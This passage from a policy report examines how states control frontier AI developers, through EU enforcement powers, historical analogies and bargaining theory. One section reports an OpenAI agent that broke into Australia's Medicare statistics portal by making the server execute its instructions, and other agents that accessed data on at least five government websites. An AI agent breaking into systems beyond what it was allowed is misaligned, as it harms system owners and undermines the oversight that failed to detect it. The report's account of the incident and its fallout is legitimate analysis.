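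The European Commission can demand documents from a provider and, if these are not enough, test the model or appoint experts to do so. It can also require access to the source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can order the provider to fix it or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $60 billion could be fined up to $1.8 billion.

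So far the Commission has relied mostly on cooperation. In July 2025 it published a code of practice that shows companies one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. In its first four months with the new powers, the Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or ordered a model off the market. Either step would probably take longer, since a provider has the right to answer the Commission's findings before it is fined and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

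If a provider refused to cooperate but stayed in Europe, the Commission could collect fines from its revenue there. If the provider left, the Commission might still fine it for past conduct, but the Act does not let the Commission force a company to sell in Europe or hand over its weights. European customers would lose the model. A complete exit is unlikely while Europe is such a large market, but a company can withhold a single product, as Meta did with a model in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. The threat of withdrawal gives the largest developers some bargaining power, especially if European businesses have no equally good substitute.

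The Act also excludes military and national-security uses, which remain the responsibility of each member state. A European defence ministry in the Pentagon's position would have to settle a dispute with a developer through its contracts and national law.

### The break-in at Medicare

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had set the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public products, to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen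 patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released in November.

Nobody in Australia noticed the break-in. OpenAI discovered it while reviewing billions of old test and training runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. The company waited until 10 September to report it, in an email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.

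The government was slow too. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read the email the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office did not hear about it until 19 September. By then, officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they did, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. The government needed OpenAI's help to understand the break-in and to control when voters learned of it.

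Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He said Australia had expressed its "extreme concern" to Altman, and told reporters he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay in notifying the government. The investigation would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

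OpenAI had already confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites when an Australian parliamentary committee questioned the company in Sydney on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who began by apologising. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

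OpenAI now promises to notify victims immediately, even when it does not fully understand an intrusion. It told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The promise is useful, but Australia still depends on the company to look for break-ins and admit them.

Australia's legal remedies are limited. The government is considering whether OpenAI broke the law. The federal criminal code can apply to someone abroad who breaks into a computer in Australia, but prosecutors must normally prove that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says it did not intend this. Prosecutors might instead argue that the company's culture tolerated such behaviour, which would be easier to prove after repeated incidents than after the first. Privacy law would help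 little if the agent saw no personal information, and a civil suit might recover no more than the cost of the investigation.

Australia's duties to report cyber incidents fall mostly on the organisation that was attacked, which in this case did not know about the attack. The government is therefore considering mandatory reporting by AI companies, which Kwon said OpenAI would support. It also plans an AI safety law for 2027. Europe's code of practice already calls for a first report within five days of learning about a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report this incident, though it is uncertain whether the code would have covered it.

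The Australian government could also stop buying from OpenAI. However, it wants American AI companies to invest in research in Australia, so it has reason not to end the relationship entirely.

### What foreign users lost in June

When the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, customers abroad lost access to them without warning but could still use the company's older models, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Britain had helped test Fable 5 but had no say in whether its hospitals could use it.

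Losing access to Mythos 5 may have hurt other governments more than losing Fable 5, because Mythos 5 is better suited to finding flaws in software. Outlook India reports that only selected American organisations still had access in early July. An American bank could therefore check its systems for weaknesses with a tool that a foreign bank lacked. Chinese officials reportedly feared that the United States would use Mythos to find flaws to exploit against China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called for China to build an equivalent.

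The Cairo Review expects the episode to drive foreign governments and businesses towards open Chinese models. Customers can lose access to a hosted model overnight, but once they have downloaded a model's weights, they can keep running it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. They would still depend on Beijing for improvements, and the October draft could give Chinese officials more say over those. A downloaded model may also be far behind the best models within a year.

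### Domestic models, public compute and state stakes

Governments had begun paying for alternatives well before June, so it is hard to credit any particular programme to the directive. Kalash, writing in July, describes a common wish not to let economies and public services depend entirely on private or foreign AI. The EU, for example, is raising money for "gigafactories", very large public-private computing centres. Other states have bought different kinds of protection:

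- *India* has committed more than $1 billion to public compute and domestic models. It gave Sarvam AI subsidised use of thousands of Nvidia chips, and the small stake it may take would be a return on that support. Sarvam's models are much smaller than the leading American ones, but they could keep some public services running if foreign access ended.
- *The United Kingdom* treats data centres as critical national infrastructure and has set aside up to £500 million for a unit that supports British AI companies. This gives the government computers and some influence at home, but no domestic substitute for Mythos.
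- *The Gulf states* use their sovereign wealth. Abu Dhabi's fund MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and is helping to pay for large data centres. The shares bring profits and contacts, but they could not have exempted Emirati users from an order that covered every foreigner.

Most of the new data centres also rely on Nvidia chips, whose export Washington can restrict. Public compute therefore reduces a country's dependence on American AI developers but leaves it dependent on the American government. Chips already installed would keep working if exports were restricted, which would give a state time to adjust. For a small country, the cheapest precaution may be to buy from more than one developer and keep a tested open model ready for essential services.

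## What do earlier cases of state control over technology show?

No state is publicly known to have taken over a frontier AI developer, so predictions about how a takeover would go rest partly on the history of other technologies. The atomic bomb is the most common example, usually cited in support of a large state project. Other examples include wartime railways and telephones, encryption, oil and the British East India Company. These cases had very different outcomes, and people who cite them usually want different things from the government.

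### The atomic bomb

In 1942 the US government wanted to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, and there was no nuclear industry to nationalise. University physicists understood the science, and industrial companies had experience building large plants, so the Army's Manhattan Project hired both. DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, that made plutonium. Subsidiaries of Union Carbide and Kodak ran uranium plants in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The government owned the plants and paid for the project, which cost about $2 billion.

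Critics had attacked DuPont's profits from the First World War, and the company did not want to look like a war profiteer again. It took a fee of one dollar for its work at Hanford, gave up any patents and left in 1946. General Electric replaced it and got a new government-funded laboratory in return.

Congress turned the wartime project into a legal monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act gave a civilian commission ownership of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. It banned private patents on nuclear weapons and made information about weapons and fissile material secret from the moment it existed, even if a private researcher discovered it with private money.

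Secrecy under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept the bomb from other countries for only a few years. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, helped by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for it at Los Alamos. The Act stopped the US from sharing nuclear information with Britain, its partner in the wartime project, but Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. In 1979 the US government won a court order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case when a newspaper published similar information.

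Companies mostly accepted the monopoly while the government was the only customer. By the early 1950s, utilities and equipment makers wanted to sell nuclear electricity, and President Eisenhower wanted to promote peaceful uses of the technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence, although the government owned the fuel until 1964. Many companies still hesitated until 1957, when Congress limited their liability for accidents. The government kept control of nuclear weapons, and contractors still run most of the plants and laboratories that make them.

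CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* uses the history of the Manhattan Project to argue for a larger Army role in AI. It says scientists made the breakthroughs, but the Army built, guarded and supplied the secret cities. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AGI project relies on the same comparison. The AI Now Institute objects that AI companies and their supporters also use it to win government support without conditions and to make any restraint on them look unpatriotic. The comparison can justify either taking the companies over or subsidising them. It can also serve as a warning, since *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of misuse under a US national AI project as low, but the risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high.

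The atomic case is most useful as a model for dividing work between the state and companies. A state could own and guard an AI facility while paying companies to run it, as the United States has done with weapons laboratories for eighty years. Starting such a project would be much harder now than in 1942, because today's developers already have investors and hundreds of millions of users.

Secrecy also protects AI less well than it protected the bomb. A country that learned how a bomb worked still had to spend years building plants to make the fissile material, whereas a thief with a model's weights needs only computers to run it. Advanced chips are more like plutonium because they are scarce and very hard to make. But plutonium had almost no civilian buyers in 1946, whereas controlling chips as tightly would disrupt a large part of the economy.

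### Railways and telephones in the First World War

The American railways and telephones had more in common with today's AI, because private companies had built them and much of the public used them. Financial History (2024) reports that by late 1917 the railways could not handle the extra traffic from the country's entry into the war. President Wilson took control of them on 28 December under a 1916 law that let him take over transport systems in wartime, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*.

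Burns explains in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)* that the US government rented the railways rather than buying them, suspended the antitrust laws that had stopped them from pooling traffic, and ordered standard locomotives that any line could use. William McAdoo, the treasury secretary, ran the system through the companies' own managers because he understood that the government could not direct two million railway workers by itself.

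In the Federal Control Act of March 1918, U.S. Congress (1918) set the terms:

- Each railway received up to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917, and the government kept any surplus.
- The government had to return the property in substantially as good repair as it had found it.
- A railway that disputed its payment could go to a board of three referees and then to the Court of Claims. In the meantime the president could pay it up to 90 per cent of the estimated amount.

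The U.S. Congress also declared the Act an emergency measure that set no policy for the future. Railway unions campaigned for permanent public ownership in 1919, but the companies got their lines back on 1 March 1920, and the government guaranteed their profits for six more months, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*.

The telephone takeover had less to do with a wartime breakdown. Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had wanted government control of the telephones since 1913. In June 1918 he told Congress that control was necessary to stop spies and that a strike could paralyse the system. According to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013), Wilson gave an assurance that he would use the power to take over the networks only if telegraph workers went on strike. He signed the resolution granting that power on 16 July and took over the telephones and telegraphs by proclamation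 six days later.

AT&T, which dominated the industry, had campaigned against state ownership for years. Its president, Theodore Vail, felt helpless when Burleson summoned him to Washington, and decided to cooperate. He told Burleson to set the compensation. The contract guaranteed AT&T's usual dividend and made the government responsible for its losses. By January 1919, a board of industry executives was running the system. When the Commercial Cable Company resisted an order to combine its undersea cables with those of its main rival, Burleson stripped its officers, directors and owners of any say in running the cables.

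Government control soon became unpopular. Burleson introduced installation fees and raised long-distance rates by 20 per cent, and later local rates, although supporters of public ownership had promised lower prices. Workers in parts of New England went on strike in April 1919. Despite the higher rates, the system lost money, and the Treasury had to pay about $13 million. In May, Vail asked Congress to return the telephones, and federal control ended on 31 July.

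The takeover changed the industry even though it lasted only a year. Burleson thought competition between telephone companies was wasteful and approved 34 mergers of competing systems. Janson and Yoo argue that he did more than Vail to restore AT&T's monopoly. A temporary takeover of AI might have a similar effect if officials merged the developers' research teams to save computing power, because the teams would be hard to separate again.

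The Supreme Court upheld the rate increases 8 to 1 as an exercise of the war power. Wilson had statutory authority from Congress, which Truman did not have when he seized the steel mills.

Thierer, who opposes state control, argues in his R Street Institute essay that government control of communications technology has repeatedly threatened competition, innovation and free speech. The more neutral *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?*, published by Built In, compares Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon to earlier tensions over railways, steel and telecommunications, when the state came to depend on systems it did not own.

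Janson and Yoo conclude that a government runs a network best when the technology is stable and needs little new investment. If so, frontier AI is a very poor candidate. But the year-long telephone takeover is weak evidence about how well officials can manage technology, because they hardly tried. It mainly tested whether voters would accept higher prices from a government. An AT&T vice president testified that Burleson had not interfered in the company's operations and that the government lost money because it could not raise rates as fast as costs rose. Wages had risen by about half during the war, and the price of copper had doubled by 1917.

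The railway terms offer the more practical lesson, because a government that wanted temporary control of an AI developer might copy them. But Anthropic is growing so fast that a three-year average would badly undervalue it. The 1918 Act let the president agree on a different sum in cases of "undeveloped or abnormal conditions", an exception that would have to apply routinely to AI developers.

Returning the property would also be harder. A locomotive in good repair was still useful after 26 months, but a model of that age would be nearly worthless, so the government would have to train successors in the meantime and then decide who owned them.

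Cost probably helped keep the telephones private. The Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, a wartime document, put the physical value of the Bell System, AT&T's network, at about $1.2 billion. It said the public's main objection to the government keeping the property would be the expense of buying it. That objection would be much stronger if the government tried to buy the leading AI developers.

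### Encryption

In the early 1990s the US government wanted foreigners to keep using encryption that the National Security Agency could break, and it wanted US police to be able to listen to encrypted calls. It couldn't control the technology by taking over a single company, because academics, software firms and hobbyists all knew how to write encryption programs, and anyone could copy the programs.

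Secrecy had already failed to keep the underlying mathematics from becoming public. In the early 1970s, researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the discovery secret, but American academics made it independently and published it in 1976.

The US State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Companies could easily get permission to export only weak versions, with keys short enough for an intelligence agency to guess. Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, therefore sold one version at home and a weaker one abroad. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with the weaker version in eight days. Software companies complained that the rules drove foreign customers to foreign competitors.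 Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after he released it in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges.

In 1993 the government also offered an alternative, the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could get both halves and decrypt the calls. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that users could block this access while keeping the encryption. Hardly anyone outside government bought the chip, and officials dropped the plan within a few years.

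Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests, although another appeals court decided in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

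In February 2016, a magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, arguing that such a tool would endanger its other customers and that the government could not force it to write code. The Justice Department dropped the case in March, after an outside party found a way into the phone. The department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not pursued every other option before going to court.

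Opponents of controls on openly published AI models cite this history to argue that such controls are futile and unconstitutional. The futility argument is convincing for models that anyone can already download, but weaker for the newest closed models. A single programmer could write PGP, but training a frontier model takes data centres worth billions of dollars, so officials know which companies to approach. The constitutional argument is also less certain than it was for Bernstein's program, because programmers read source code to understand a method, and nobody can read model weights that way.

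Apple's case is a better comparison for the Pentagon's threat to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. In both disputes the government wanted a company to weaken a safeguard built into its own product, and no court decided whether the government could force the company to do so. The FBI found another way into the phone, and the Pentagon found other suppliers. The government would be more likely to pursue such a dispute to a conclusion if the developer had no close rival.

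### Oil

Iran wanted control of its oil industry and a larger share of the revenue. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, had found the oil, built the world's largest refinery at Abadan and employed most of the senior engineers. The British government owned just over half of the company, which in 1950 paid far more in British taxes than in royalties to Iran. In 1951 the Iranian parliament nationalised the industry under Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh.

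The company withdrew its British staff and threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil. Other large oil companies joined the boycott, and Iran could find few tankers. Its oil output fell by more than 90 per cent. In 1953, a coup supported by British and American intelligence services removed Mossadegh. Under a settlement the next year, Iran remained the formal owner, but a consortium of Western companies ran the fields and took half the profits. Iran did not take over operations until 1973.

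Saudi Arabia took control of its oil industry slowly and with much less trouble. Four American companies owned Aramco, which produced nearly all the country's oil. The government bought 25 per cent of Aramco in 1973, raised its share to 60 per cent in 1974 and had paid for the rest by 1980. The former owners kept supplying engineers and selling much of the oil, so they had reason to cooperate. Aramco had also been training Saudis for decades. Ali Al-Naimi, who had joined in 1947 as an office boy, became its first Saudi president in 1984.

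The Saudi government gained control over some important decisions at Aramco before it owned most of the company. In October 1973, when Aramco was still three-quarters American-owned, it carried out the government's oil embargo against the United States.

The oil cases come into debates about AI mainly through the theory of the obsolescing bargain, in which a company loses bargaining power once it has built something it cannot move. A data centre, like a refinery, cannot be moved. But oil in the ground keeps its value while a government learns to produce it, and Saudi Arabia had decades to learn. A government that seized a data centre and the AI models in it would have perhaps a year before the models fell far behind newer ones.

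Iran's 1951 nationalisation of its British-owned oil industry is a better comparison for countries that host American data centres than for the United States itself. Iran took over a foreign company backed by a powerful government, and Britain responded by cutting off Iran's customers. If the United Arab Emirates seized American-owned computers on its territory, the US government could similarly cut off its supply of replacement chips. If the US government took over Anthropic, the company would have no foreign government to organise a boycott on its behalf.

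### The East India Company

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a trading business whose royal charter gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters let it raise troops, make peace and mint money. It conquered Bengal in 1757, won the right to tax the province in 1765 and eventually ruled much of India. By 1803 its army had some 200,000 men, about twice as many as the British Army, according to the historian William Dalrymple in DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*.

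At first the state mostly wanted money. In 1767 it agreed to let the East India Company keep Bengal's tax revenue in return for £400,000 a year, but within a few years the company could not pay. In 1773 Parliament lent it about £1.4 million and gave it advantages in selling tea in America, which angered the colonists and led to the Boston Tea Party. The Regulating Act of the same year put India under a governor-general, Warren Hastings, but the government still depended on the profits of the company it was regulating. Hastings had to raise as much revenue as possible to help repay the loan, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *America Doesn’t Need a New East India Company* points out.

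The directors of the English East India Company resisted government control. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, studied records of 16,740 meetings of the company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. Early on, the company generally presented its power to rule as a privilege granted by the Crown. After the conquest of Bengal, directors increasingly claimed it as their own right. They insisted most on choosing their own officials in India, because letters took ten months to go there and back, and an official could start a war in the meantime.

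Wars also helped the East India Company resist Parliament. In June 1782 Parliament asked the company's directors to remove Warren Hastings. They agreed in August but changed their minds in October, arguing that it would be wrong to weaken his authority at such a critical time. Pitt's India Act of 1784 then made the company share control with six government commissioners and forbade it to pursue conquest. Hastings kept fighting wars he had authorised himself until he left India, and Parliament's later attempt to impeach him failed.

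The East India Company stopped trading in 1833 and from then on only administered territory. After the Indian uprising of 1857, Parliament transferred the company's army and government to the Crown in 1858. The company dissolved in 1874.

Dalrymple compares the East India Company with today's technology companies and concludes that states can control corporations if they have the political courage. But he writes that Parliament was trying to restrain a company's violence with the Regulating Act of 1773, whereas the Trump administration, in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, wanted to remove limits that a company had placed on violence. This contrast makes Parliament's motives look slightly better than they were, because Parliament also wanted the company to repay its loan.

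Other writers apply the analogy from the perspective of the countries that the East India Company ruled. *The Invisible Charter* argues that states that cannot inspect, copy or refuse foreign AI systems may gradually lose the power to set their own rules. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) uses the comparison to support an Indian AI industry, and quotes the head of an Indian AI company who calls self-reliance an existential necessity. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the loss of access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 strengthened his argument. However, the US government cut off foreign users in that case, while Anthropic wanted to keep serving them.

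The East India Company's history shows how long a government can tolerate a dangerous business that brings it money. It also shows how hard it is to supervise people who know much more than their supervisors, a problem that AI regulators share. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI developer could defy its own government today, because the company had soldiers and territory thousands of miles from London, while Anthropic's offices and most of the data centres it uses are within reach of American courts and police.

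### The five cases compared with AI

| Case | Who paid for development | Copying or moving the asset | Civilian use at the time | War | The state's own skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | The US government | Knowledge spread within years; making the material required huge plants | Almost none in 1946 | Second World War, then the Cold War | Strong in construction and security; contractors and universities did much of the rest |
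| Railways and telephones | Mostly private investors | Impossible to copy cheaply or move | Very wide | First World War | Weak; company managers stayed |
| Encryption | Academics and companies, with some public research money | Easy to copy anywhere | Small in 1991, nearly universal by 2016 | None directly; a terrorist attack in 2015 | Excellent code-breakers, but no control over who wrote programs |
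| Oil | Foreign companies | Wells and refineries could not move; engineers and tankers could | Very wide, mostly abroad | Cold War; Arab–Israeli war in 1973 | Weak in Iran in 1951; strong in Saudi Arabia by 1980 |
| East India Company | Private investors, later Indian taxpayers | Territory could not move; officials and money could | Millions lived under its rule | Frequent wars in India | Few at first; the Crown took over the company's army and officials |
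| Frontier AI | Mostly private investors | Weights take minutes or hours to copy; data centres cannot move; researchers can | Hundreds of millions of users | No war between major powers, but rivalry with China | Some ability to test models; no public sign that it could train one at the frontier |

Unlike any of the five earlier cases, frontier AI combines a production process that only a few companies can afford with an asset that anyone can copy. It is therefore relatively easy for a government to find and threaten a frontier AI developer, but hard to keep exclusive control of a model once several people have copies.

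States that took control of an operation and kept it running also kept most of the existing staff. McAdoo relied on railway managers, Burleson on AT&T's executives and Saudi Arabia on Aramco's staff, and the Crown inherited the East India Company's officials. Iran lost its foreign engineers in 1951 and soon lost most of its output, although the boycott would have done great damage even if they had stayed. These cases suggest that a government would need AI researchers' cooperation as much as their employer's computers. It would probably have more trouble getting that cooperation than Burleson did, because a telephone manager in 1918 had few other networks to join, while a leading AI researcher can move to a competitor or another country.

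### Choosing cases by their outcome

Earlier cases are a fairer guide to policy when we choose them by what people could have known beforehand, such as who owned the technology and whether its experts could leave, and then look at the failures as well as the successes. Choosing cases for a desired outcome makes it easy to find a precedent for almost any policy.

Supporters of a national AI project cite the atomic bomb but rarely the nuclear-powered aircraft. The US government began work on one in 1946, with the same technology and some of the same contractors. It spent about $1 billion over 15 years, and President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961 before any such aircraft had flown. The Manhattan Project shows that a state can succeed at a very difficult technical project in wartime, but not how often states succeed.

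Opponents of state control can be just as selective in their examples. The American telephone takeover failed politically within a year, but Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That* notes that most other countries ran their telephones through the state. Many did so for most of the twentieth century. Janson and Yoo say that the European networks grew more slowly, so the comparison still favours private ownership, but it suggests that state control leads to slow growth more than to collapse. The internet also complicates Thierer's warning about communications technology, because it grew partly out of ARPANET, a network that the Pentagon paid for and controlled.

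In 1994, Congress required telephone companies to build their networks so that the police could carry out lawful wiretaps. The law offered the companies money towards the cost of changing existing equipment, and they complied. The Clipper chip, which people often cite to argue that governments always lose to new technology, was failing that same year. The telephone companies were limited in number, and all of them needed to operate in the United States. Frontier AI developers are more like them in this respect than like the hobbyists who copied PGP.

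Other companies besides the East India Company also governed territory. The Hudson's Bay Company controlled much of what is now Canada under a royal charter of 1670. It surrendered the land in 1870 for £300,000 and some property rights, and stayed in business as a retailer until 2025. The people living there had not agreed to the transfer, and Métis in the Red River settlement had risen against it in 1869. But the company itself gave up its power through a negotiated sale. For a government that wants control of a business, that sale is at least as relevant as the violent end of company rule in India.

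## What do formal models predict about bargaining between a state and a developer?

A formal model of bargaining specifies the players, their possible moves and how much each player values each outcome. Researchers use it to work out what the players would do if each pursued its own interests. Economists and political scientists developed the most useful theories by thinking about coal mines, prisons and wars, so applying them to AI takes some judgement.

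The government mostly has a smaller role in recent models of AI. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), the government provides a subsidy in a game between competing developers and a company that deploys their models. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) studies how developers would respond to rules on openness. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) covers the race between developers but leaves open what happens when a state pressures its own companies.

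### Who moves first?

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) models a regulator and an AI firm as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move and responds. The firm chooses its investment, research and deployment to get the highest return, which includes long-term competitiveness as well as profit. The regulator chooses rules that keep the risks low. Whichever player leads predicts the other's response to each possible move and picks the move with the best result for itself.

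Suppose a developer would earn 10 by releasing a model immediately and 7 by testing it first. If the regulator moves first, it can announce a penalty of 4 for releasing without tests, which cuts the gain from immediate release to 6 and makes testing the better choice. If the developer moves first, it can release the model before any penalty exists. The regulator must then either tolerate the model or take it away from people who already use it.

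In theory, a regulator that announces a penalty before the developer acts does at least as well as it would if both moved at once, provided that a developer with two equally good responses picks the one the regulator prefers. This result depends on the regulator sticking to the penalty. If the developer thinks the regulator will waive it once the AI model is popular, the announcement achieves nothing.

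Zhang and colleagues propose that firms lead in civil uses, and that the regulator lead in military and safety-critical uses and on any system above a certain level of capability. They argue for this division but do not derive it mathematically, and they do not solve the game for a real case. One of their reasons for letting firms lead in civil uses is that officials find it hard to foresee where AI is going. The same reason counts against having the regulator lead on the most capable systems, because a leader has to predict the follower's response and officials know even less about the newest frontier models.

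Who moved first seemed to matter in June 2026. The government had to order Fable 5 withdrawn after its launch, but it needed only a request to limit GPT-5.6 before its launch. The Pentagon also tried to move first when it published its "any lawful use" rule in January. If the National Security Agency signs a contract without that clause, other suppliers will have less reason to believe the rule is fixed.

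### Who decides the uses nobody foresaw?

No contract can cover every future use of a technology. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, a 1986 paper by Grossman and Hart, distinguishes the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights, which cover everything the contract leaves out. In their theory, owning an asset means holding its residual control rights.

In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) uses the example of a power plant and a coal mine to explain why these rights matter. The two sign a long contract, and the plant's owner builds beside the mine. Ten years later the plant needs low-ash coal, which the contract does not mention. The mine can demand a high price because coal from elsewhere would be expensive to transport, a problem economists call hold-up. In the model, the parties renegotiate and the plant gets the right coal, so the harm is to the earlier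 decision about where to build. An owner who expects hold-up may build at an equal distance from several mines, even though that costs more. Buying the mine would remove the danger, but the mine's manager would then have less reason to look for improvements, since the new owner could take part of the gain. These results depend on the assumption that some important investments cannot be written into a contract.

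The theory fits the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic quite well, though it was not designed for AI. According to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the original contract had no "all lawful use" clause, and the department asked for one later. By then Claude was the only language model successfully deployed on classified networks. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) cites press reports that the military used Claude for strikes in the Middle East within hours of Trump's ban. The department was therefore exposed to hold-up by Anthropic. Anthropic was also exposed to new demands from the department, because it had invested in serving the military. When the Pentagon signed up eight suppliers, it acted much like an owner who builds between several mines to avoid depending on one.

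Anthropic's two exceptions were specific rights. They ruled out two uses and left the department to decide the rest. "Any lawful use" would have given the department the residual right over every use, including those nobody had thought of yet.

The value of that right depends on what "lawful" means. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that OpenAI's national-security lead took the word to refer to the law at the time of signing. On that reading, the developer agrees to a fixed limit. If it refers to the law on the day of use, the government can expand its own rights, because the department can change many of the relevant rules itself.

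The clause would still let the developer decide how to train the next version and what it refuses to do. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes a similar gap with AI agents, where a user may hold an account but the platform can decide in practice whether an automated agent may use it. Likewise, a department with an unlimited licence might find that the model refuses a task or that the company's filters block it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) says that new federal procurement standards require irrevocable rights of use. Such rights might stop a supplier from withdrawing a model, but would not by themselves determine how the supplier trains the next one.

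Every possible holder of the right to decide on unforeseen uses has drawbacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers the same problem with personal data. An organisation that holds the right will exploit new uses, while people who must approve every use get tired of being asked. An intermediary may have its own interests or come under someone else's control. With military AI, the corresponding choices are the department, the developer and an independent body. The Pentagon was objecting to repeated approvals when it complained about having to call Anthropic for exceptions.

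### Private research and public force

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) applies the theory to public services. A politician and a manager agree on a basic service and a price. The manager then works on ways to cut costs, which also reduce quality, and on ways to improve quality. Afterwards the two sides renegotiate and split any gains equally.

If the manager owns the facility, he can cut costs without permission and ignore the loss of quality. He needs the government's agreement to be paid for an improvement, so he gets half its value. A public employee needs permission for both cost cuts and improvements, and is easier to replace. Suppose an improvement is worth 100 and the government could keep 60 of that if it replaced the employee. The two then bargain only over the other 40, so the employee gets 20, compared with 50 for a private owner. The model therefore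 predicts that private suppliers will cut costs too much and that public employees will innovate too little.

Hart and colleagues conclude that weapons production suits private companies, because innovation matters a lot and contracts can specify how a weapon must perform. Foreign policy suits public employees, because nobody can say in advance what the work will involve. They also oppose privatising the armed forces. A company that owned the country's nuclear weapons, for example, might withhold them in an emergency until the government paid a huge sum. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it might have to wait for the company to break its contract before acting against it, and by then it could be too late.

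Frontier AI resembles weapons design because research is so important, and foreign policy because nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. The theory therefore seems to favour private research with strong public control over the model copies the armed forces depend on. Such control is compatible with private ownership, since Hart and colleagues note that the right to use a facility may matter more than who owns it.

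### When the investment cannot leave

In 1971, the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described how a government can attract a large investment with favorable terms, then demand more once the company has built something it cannot move. He called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original deal becomes obsolete as the company loses bargaining power.

Suppose that a data centre costs $10 billion to build and will earn $14 billion after running costs, and that the state promises to take $2 billion in tax. The company expects a profit of $2 billion and builds it. The state then raises its demand to $13 billion. The company pays, because it would lose $9 billion by paying and $10 billion by walking away. A company that foresees this will not build unless it gets some protection. This result depends on the investment being sunk and immovable, and it is weaker if the state also wants more data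 centres, because the company can refuse to build them.

In AI, only part of the investment is trapped in this way, because a developer can move its weights and researchers but not its data centres. The chips in the data centres also age, so a state that wants up-to-date computing needs more investment or its own supply of chips.

Hart points out that buying a mine would achieve little if its manager were indispensable, because as an employee she could still demand a large share of the value. He gives the example of a project worth $120 with its manager and nothing without her. If she has equal bargaining power, she can reduce her debt to $60 by threatening to leave. Similarly, a state that seized a laboratory might have to share much of its value with the researchers, on top of any compensation to the former owners.

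The obsolescing bargain is therefore a better guide to the future of foreign-owned data centres than to that of a developer's research.

### Why a mutually beneficial deal can fail

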